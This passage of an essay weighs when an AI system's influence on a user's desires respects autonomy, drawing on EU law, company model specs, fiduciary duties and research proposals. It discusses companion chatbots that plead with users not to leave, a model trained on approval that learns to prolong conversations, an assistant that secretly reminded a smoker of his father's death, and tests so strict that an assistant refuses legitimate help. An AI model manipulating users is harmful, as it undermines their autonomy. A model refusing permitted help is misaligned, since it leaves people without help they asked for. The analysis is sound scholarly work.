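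The companion can lawfully give the student honest reasons to feel better about his evenings. If it pleads with him every time he tries to log off, and he fails his exams, the ban might apply. A regulator would still have to show that the pleading caused the failure, even though on any one night he decided only to stay another twenty minutes. None of the conditions concerns what the provider gains, so a charity's app and a company's app would have to meet the same standard, even if only the company earned more when he stayed.

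A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on that list, though the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the first ban can cover systems that exploit other weaknesses.

### Behaviour or preferences

The ban refers to distorted behaviour, not distorted preferences. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised this wording in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* while the Act was still a draft, arguing that preferences and behaviour shape each other. When a system learns what someone likes, it changes how it treats them, which changes what they do and then what they like. If a system alters preferences now and the harmful behaviour comes much later, the system could fall outside a law that covers only behaviour. They wanted the Act to expressly prohibit systems that purposefully and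 materially manipulate preferences.

The final Act kept the wording about behaviour, as the passage quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* shows. The Commission's guidelines come closer to the proposal by stating that subliminal techniques include those that influence how people form values and opinions, but the other conditions for the prohibition must still be met.

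The lonely woman's case shows why this could matter. Suppose that after a year with her companion, she turns down a job near her friends because she no longer cares about seeing them. She knows what the job pays, where it is and what she is giving up. Her decision is well informed and fits her present preferences, so it is hard to say that anything impaired her ability to decide. If the companion wronged her, it did so earlier, by changing what she cared about.

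Naming preferences in the law would let a regulator consider that earlier change. But courts would also have to decide which changes count as distortions, a task the present wording partly avoids. They might do this by estimating what the woman would have wanted without the companion. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike something, so even an assistant that recommends a song can change one. The requirement of significant harm would exclude the song recommendation but wouldn't settle the woman's case.

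The European Commission has since proposed rules for children that address attachment more directly. *Protecting Youth Autonomy from Relational AI* (Zarkos, 2026) describes Article 14 of the proposed EU KIDS Act, which covers companions and general chatbots that minors can use. The article deals with behaviour likely to create emotional dependency, calls for measures against addictive use, and limits by default how a system can reuse what a child said earlier. Most providers would have to test their systems before release and monitor them afterwards, but the smallest companies would be exempt.

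These rules wouldn't apply to the student at twenty, but if he were fifteen, they could require the company to prevent the dependency he is asking the companion to make him comfortable with. Zarkos compared Article 14 with seven ways chatbots can form bonds with young people, and found that it only partly addresses the possibility that chatbots replace human relationships. He also cautions that nobody has shown that the safeguards work, and that feeling close to a chatbot isn't in itself a harm.

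### What companies promise

AI companies publish their own rules, which can cover requests that the law does not. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. One is human agency, which means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

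Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passages that matter most for requests to change a desire. Under the Model Spec, a model should consider how the user might respond if given missing information, shown overlooked consequences or allowed more time to think. But it should not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually conclude as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone really wants.

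By this standard, a model can help the smoker and, when he looks for an excuse to smoke, remind him why he wanted to stop. It can ask the student what he feels guilty about and what he would give up for the extra hours, but it can't decide for him that he really wants to cut down. If he still wants to be content after thinking it over, the Spec seems to allow the model to help. The Spec also tells models not to adopt a point of view merely because they think the user wants to hear it, which would rule out automatically reassuring the student.

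Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The student's request is a difficult case, and it becomes harder if another company has built the companion on OpenAI's model. OpenAI lets developers direct their own applications within limits, and this developer may want the student to keep using the companion.

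Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company calls "the final authority on our vision for Claude", has a similar role. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to the document, and that the document doesn't fully fit some of the company's specialised models. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Researchers can still use such documents to test whether a model behaves as its maker promised. But the company that profits from the student's evenings can also rewrite its promises, and he usually can't enforce them.

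### Human coaches charge money too

Someone could object that the same suspicion would apply to therapy. A therapist who charges by the hour earns more when her clients keep coming, yet few people think this makes therapy manipulative. Clients know they are paying, and a therapist who helps people recover gets recommended to others. A quitting app that works could also benefit from recommendations.

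This is a good reply to the claim that payment by itself spoils help, but a weaker defence of companies that earn more the longer people stay. A therapist with a waiting list loses little when a client recovers, because someone else takes the hour. An app can serve everyone at once, so no one is waiting to replace a user who leaves. Its maker can also test many versions of a goodbye message on a million users, which a therapist can't do. And a therapist who prolongs treatment for money has to decide to do so, whereas a model trained on users' approval can learn to keep people talking without anyone deciding that it should.

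A provider's incentives also depend on how it charges. If users pay a flat fee, long conversations raise the provider's computing costs, and its most profitable customer may be someone who pays every month and rarely logs on. That company has little reason to want the student to spend his evenings using the assistant, though it still has a reason to discourage him from cancelling.

Some human advisers, such as lawyers and trustees, owe their clients more than honesty. They are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to put another person's interests first in the matters they handle for that person. They must act with care, and their duty of loyalty forbids them to profit at the client's expense. If their interests conflict with the client's, they generally need the client's consent after full disclosure. Coaches and app companies don't usually owe such duties.

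Unlike the EU's ban, a fiduciary duty would apply to the conflict of interest itself, so nobody would have to prove that the provider used a manipulative technique or caused significant harm. The smoker's app would have to tell him when he no longer needed it, even though he might then stop paying. The student's companion would have to tell him, before it began, that the company earns more if he becomes content with longer evenings, and he could still agree.

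After that, it is harder to say what loyalty to the student requires. Once he is content, the company could claim that long evenings in the app serve his interests, but it would be judging his interests by desires it helped create. One remedy is to require the company to serve the aims he had before the change, such as passing his exams and seeing his friends, until he revises them with someone who has no stake in the result.

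A provider under a strict duty could also become paternalistic if it refused every request it thought unwise. Lawyers usually handle this by giving advice and then letting the client choose the goal. An assistant could do the same for the smoker. For the student, it could explain the conflict of interest and suggest that he first talk about his guilt with a friend, or with an assistant whose provider doesn't make money from how he spends his evenings.

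## Proposals that combine several tests

Several writers have combined tests because no single test reliably shows whether a change in desire respects autonomy. A fiduciary duty would restrain the company behind the student's companion chatbot, but it wouldn't settle whether his new contentment was his own. A reversibility test would count against helping the smoker, because he wants his craving gone for good. A test of later approval would favour the companion chatbot even though the chatbot may have produced that approval.

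### Steering a change while it happens

Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) starts from three claims: people's values can change, only some of these changes are legitimate, and AI systems increasingly affect how these changes happen. Ammann judges legitimacy only by how a change comes about, not by whether the new value is good, because the person's standard for judging that has changed too.

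On this account, a change is more legitimate the more the person determines the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozes off at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens carefully for weeks until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system keeps suggesting videos about it. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't. Finley's is in between, because nobody forced the videos on Finley, but Finley never set out to love jazz, and the platform may have encouraged compulsive watching.

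This proposal combines the historical view with the requirement that people have chances to turn back during a change, as Callard's music student does. The smoker's case does well, since his assistant explained the exercises and asked in the second week whether he wanted to continue. The saver can stop whenever she likes, but she can't steer the method because she doesn't know what it is. The lonely woman's case resembles Finley's.

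Some worthwhile changes are hard to steer halfway through. The smoker might ask his assistant to ignore any request he makes in the first three days to abandon his attempt to quit. He would be less able to change course during those days, but he would have chosen that himself. Ammann accepts that a test of legitimacy will sometimes rule out good results, such as everyone becoming peaceful at the press of a button, but thinks that abandoning the test would risk much worse.

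### The wrong of preventing a change

Ammann also argues that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes. A society that stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change them would restrict their freedom, even if they were content with their values.

An assistant could have this effect without forbidding anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which people who turn a value into a measure attend only to what the measure covers, and so become less able to notice that it is a poor measure. A student who watches her grade average may stop noticing whether she is curious about anything. Similarly, if a man asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby and it considers only his current tastes, he may never come across a hobby that would have changed them.

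If preventing a change can be wrong, refusing to help isn't automatically the safe choice. Tests so strict that the smoker fails them would keep him from a change he has directed himself.

### Five constraints on influence

Kanwal and Tran turn their conditions for healthy preference development into five constraints, all of which a system must satisfy while it pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being.

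The coherence constraint limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. For example, someone may take on extra work to support a family until the work damages family life. The system would add up such conflict over time and keep the total below a set level. Under the empowerment constraint, the more uncertain the system's estimate of what someone wants, the more it should keep that person's options open, including the option to change their mind later.

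Under the epistemic constraint, a system must not act in ways expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This offers little protection to the employee who wrongly thinks he will never be promoted. An assistant could remove his ambition without questioning this belief and still comply, because the error would be no larger than before. Kanwal and Tran allow a system to correct errors when it has reliable evidence, but they don't require it to.

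The endorsement constraint is

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time T, and D measures how dissatisfied the person would be when looking back with those preferences. The limit ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will allow.

The constraint on influence compares the person's expected preferences under the assistant's behaviour, π, with their expected preferences under some baseline behaviour, π₀. The gap at time t is

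Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where E is an average over the ways things might go and d is a measure of distance. The gaps must add up to no more than a budget, B, and no single gap may exceed a cap, δ.

A score from 0 to 100 could measure how strongly the lonely woman prefers the chatbot to her friends. In this example, the score would have stayed at 10 without the chatbot, but with it the expected scores after one, two, three and four months are 15, 25, 35 and 45. The gaps are 5, 15, 25 and 35, which add up to 80. If the budget for the total is 60 and the cap on each gap is 30, the chatbot stays within both limits for three months and exceeds both in the fourth.

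The same arithmetic penalises lasting success. If the smoker's craving falls to 0 and stays there, when it would otherwise have stayed at 80, the gap is 80 in every later month, and he will eventually exhaust any fixed budget. The cap applies to the distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. It would therefore stop his craving from ever falling far below 80, however gradually it fell. A limit on the change from one month to the next would control speed better.

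Averaging causes a different problem. If a conversation is equally likely to move the man with the job offer two points towards his career or two points away from it, the expected shift is zero, so the formula would show no influence even though the conversation is certain to move him.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing someone with how they would have been without intervention works badly for addiction, because that baseline includes the harm. They allow other baselines, and suggest a human tutor for education. For the smoker, designers could use what a good human counsellor would have achieved. His large change would then use up little of the budget.

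### Looking back from the end

The endorsement constraint has the weakness of any test that relies on later approval, because the chatbot does better on it the more completely it wins the lonely woman over. Sharma and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they looked for distorted values, because they relied on users to express regret.

The result also depends on the choice of T. In his irritable second week, the smoker might say he wishes he had never started, but after three months he is glad he did. Kanwal and Tran recognise this and mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a period. That would help with the smoker, because his bad fortnight would count for less. It wouldn't help much with the woman, who may be glad in every month after the first.

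The limit on influence does help with her case, because the chatbot can't satisfy it by making her glad. In the example, the chatbot would have to stop in the fourth month whatever she said. This is a good reason to combine tests, because an influence that corrupts one may not affect another.

But somebody has to choose the budget, the baseline and the way of measuring distance. Kanwal and Tran leave these choices open and say they involve moral commitments. They call their constraints "meta-preferences", a term from Franklin and colleagues, but here designers impose the constraints, not the people whose preferences are changing. A smoker who wants a large, fast change would need some way to raise his own budget.

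### What an assistant could do differently

Some proposals are easier to put into practice because they concern how an assistant behaves in a conversation. Buijsman and colleagues recommend several of these for decision-support systems, to protect both people's competence and the authenticity of their values.

One measure is to give the system a defined role that leaves part of the work to people. Buijsman and colleagues describe a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in which a radiologist and an AI system examined scans independently, and patients had further tests if either found something suspicious. Screening improved, and the radiologist kept practising the whole skill. An assistant could likewise let the employee write his own reasons for giving up the promotion, then ask him questions about them. This mainly supports endorsement, because he would be approving of a case he had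 made himself.

Buijsman and colleagues also want systems to warn people when advice may be unreliable. Their example is NarxCare, which predicts whether patients asking for opioids might be addicted. It can count painkillers bought for a pet, so it would help doctors if the system showed that a vet had prescribed them. The employee's assistant could say that it has only his account and that nobody has asked the firm why it rejected him. This serves the test of circumstances by helping him find out whether his options are as narrow as he thinks. Buijsman and colleagues admit that such warnings still need testing.

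They recommend that people regularly do some tasks without AI to keep their skills. A week without the chatbot could show the lonely woman whether she still enjoys her friends' company, which would help keep the change in her desires reversible. The chatbot could also let conversations end. Chen and Hiniker's participants reported that their companion chatbots finished every turn with another question, even after a natural stopping point. When one man said that his chatbot's words had made him feel better, it asked him to describe the feeling.

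Pauses for reflection, or positive friction, help meet the test of process by giving people a chance to notice an influence. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One made users draft their own answer before it replied, another responded only with questions, and a third showed its text only while users held down four keys. All six made people feel more ownership of what they wrote than an ordinary chatbot did, but also made the tasks slower and more demanding. Even holding down keys increased the feeling of ownership, perhaps because it made copying impractical and people had to write more themselves. The same obstacle helped some users and hindered others. The study also measured ownership of writing rather than of desires, so it is only modest evidence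 that friction would help the man with the job offer.

A pause may achieve little if the person doesn't know what to look for. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and others with a writing assistant that was biased for or against social media. Only 10% of participants detected the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30% when it didn't. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026), a study of AI coaching, recommends that designers state the values behind an assistant's prompts, offer several suggestions that users can ignore, and get users' consent before using friction to challenge them.

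Other measures serve the test of conduct. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, asks organisations to define where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins in their own setting, and to monitor interactions against that definition. It also asks them to tell users when an output is intended to influence them. A company that offers AI companions would have to examine its farewell messages if it followed the framework.

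These measures can conflict with Ammann's second demand, because an assistant that adapts too closely to someone's present values may prevent the kind of change Ammann wants to protect.

### Requiring every test

The next table applies the five tests to three cases. The smoker's exercises are open, and he or she has agreed to them. The employee is close to retirement, knows that his firm discriminates against him, and would rather let the promotion go. The company that runs the lonely woman's AI assistant chose the assistant's farewell message because it kept users online.

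| Test | Smoker | Employee | Companion user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Passes | Passes | Passes, but only afterwards |
| Circumstances | Passes | Fails | Doubtful |
| Process | Passes | Passes | Doubtful |
| Reversibility | Fails | Passes if he keeps a record of his old reasons | Doubtful |
| Conduct | Passes | Passes | Fails |

If a change must pass every test, the chatbot may not encourage the woman's attachment, which seems right. But the assistant must also refuse to help the smoker, because his craving won't come back, and the employee, because his firm is unjust, even though neither man gains anything from the refusal. Ruan's combined standard would be even harder to meet, since it also requires that people have a part in governing the systems that shape their choices.

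Adding tests also adds chances to reject an acceptable change by mistake. If each of the five tests wrongly fails 10% of acceptable changes, and these mistakes are independent, an acceptable change has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of passing all five. The rule would then reject about 41% of the changes it should allow.

Requiring several conditions at once makes more sense when someone acts without asking. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, discuss a man who boards the wrong train while distracted by conversation, and a friend who pulls him off. They think such paternalism is justified only if all four of these conditions hold. The friend must know what the man would choose if he were well informed, the man must be missing a relevant fact, there must be no chance to tell him, and the burden on him must be proportionate. An assistant in a conversation can nearly always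 tell the person, so it will hardly ever meet the third condition, and the assistant that secretly reminded the smoker of his father's death did not meet it.

London and Heidari set two conditions that an AI system must always meet. It may never leave someone without a way to live above a basic minimum, and it may never take away a life plan the person values most without leaving one at least as good. To provide a meaningful benefit, though, it need only improve either the person's basic capabilities or their best available life plans. This division is sensible, but London and Heidari treat people's values as fixed. If the employee's assistant also spoiled his chances of promotion, it would take away something he values now but would no longer value once his ambition had gone.

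### Accepting any one test

A more permissive rule would allow any change that passes at least one test. It would let the assistant help the smoker and the employee. It would also allow the secret reminders, because the smoker wanted to lose his craving and is glad to have lost it. And it would let the companion keep deepening the woman's attachment, because she approves.

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) explains why her approval shouldn't be enough. People don't guard against a system that seems to care about them, and after long use it may take over things they used to do themselves, such as forming their own reasons or consulting people who might disagree. She could agree to everything the companion suggests after she has stopped doing these things. The paper concludes that apparent consent is not evidence of autonomy and that disclosure alone can't solve the problem.

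A company could also choose whichever test was easiest to pass. For example, it could add a button that deletes the companion and describe the woman's attachment as reversible, even though her friends have stopped calling and deleting the companion may not bring them back.

### Letting the stakes and the depth decide

The remaining option is to require more of changes that matter more. Kanwal and Tran similarly suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so that a system with slight and passing effects needs fewer safeguards than one that lasts and adapts to its user. Their layers of preference also roughly indicate how deep a preference is, from a passing want to a value that guides a whole life.

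A simple version might require a change to pass one test if it affects a passing want, three if it lastingly changes a single desire, and four if it affects someone's career or close relationships. The smoker needs to pass three and passes four. The employee needs to pass four and does if he writes down why he once wanted the promotion, which his assistant could usefully suggest. The woman's attachment needs to pass four and clearly passes only one.

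But counting gives the same score to the employee who is only missing a qualification. He also passes four tests, because he sincerely wants the change, the assistant is open and honest, and he can keep the same record. He fails only the test of circumstances, because his belief about his options is false. The rule would therefore let the assistant start before he has emailed the firm, even though he could find out in a day why he isn't being promoted, which the first man already knows. The rule has to specify which tests matter in which cases, as well as how many.

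The rule must also apply to conversations taken together. Each evening with the companion changes the woman very little, so a rule applied to each evening separately would never require more than one test. A running total like Kanwal and Tran's budget would deal with this, provided it counted a change the person had asked for only once rather than every month.

Doctors and lawyers have argued over a similar sliding scale in medicine, where some hold that a patient needs greater decision-making ability when more is at stake. Under this standard, a patient may count as able to accept a safe treatment but unable to refuse it, because refusing is more dangerous. An assistant could introduce the same bias. If its developers admired ambition, it might treat losing ambition as far more serious than gaining it, and so put every obstacle in the employee's way but none in the way of a colleague who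 wanted to work harder.

The stakes also differ between people who make the same request. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a recommendation can matter far more to someone with few reserves or little access to other guidance. One man who gives up on promotion may lose some pride, while another may be unable to pay his rent. An assistant can't tell the two apart from the request alone, but it can ask the person what he would lose if he turned out to be wrong.
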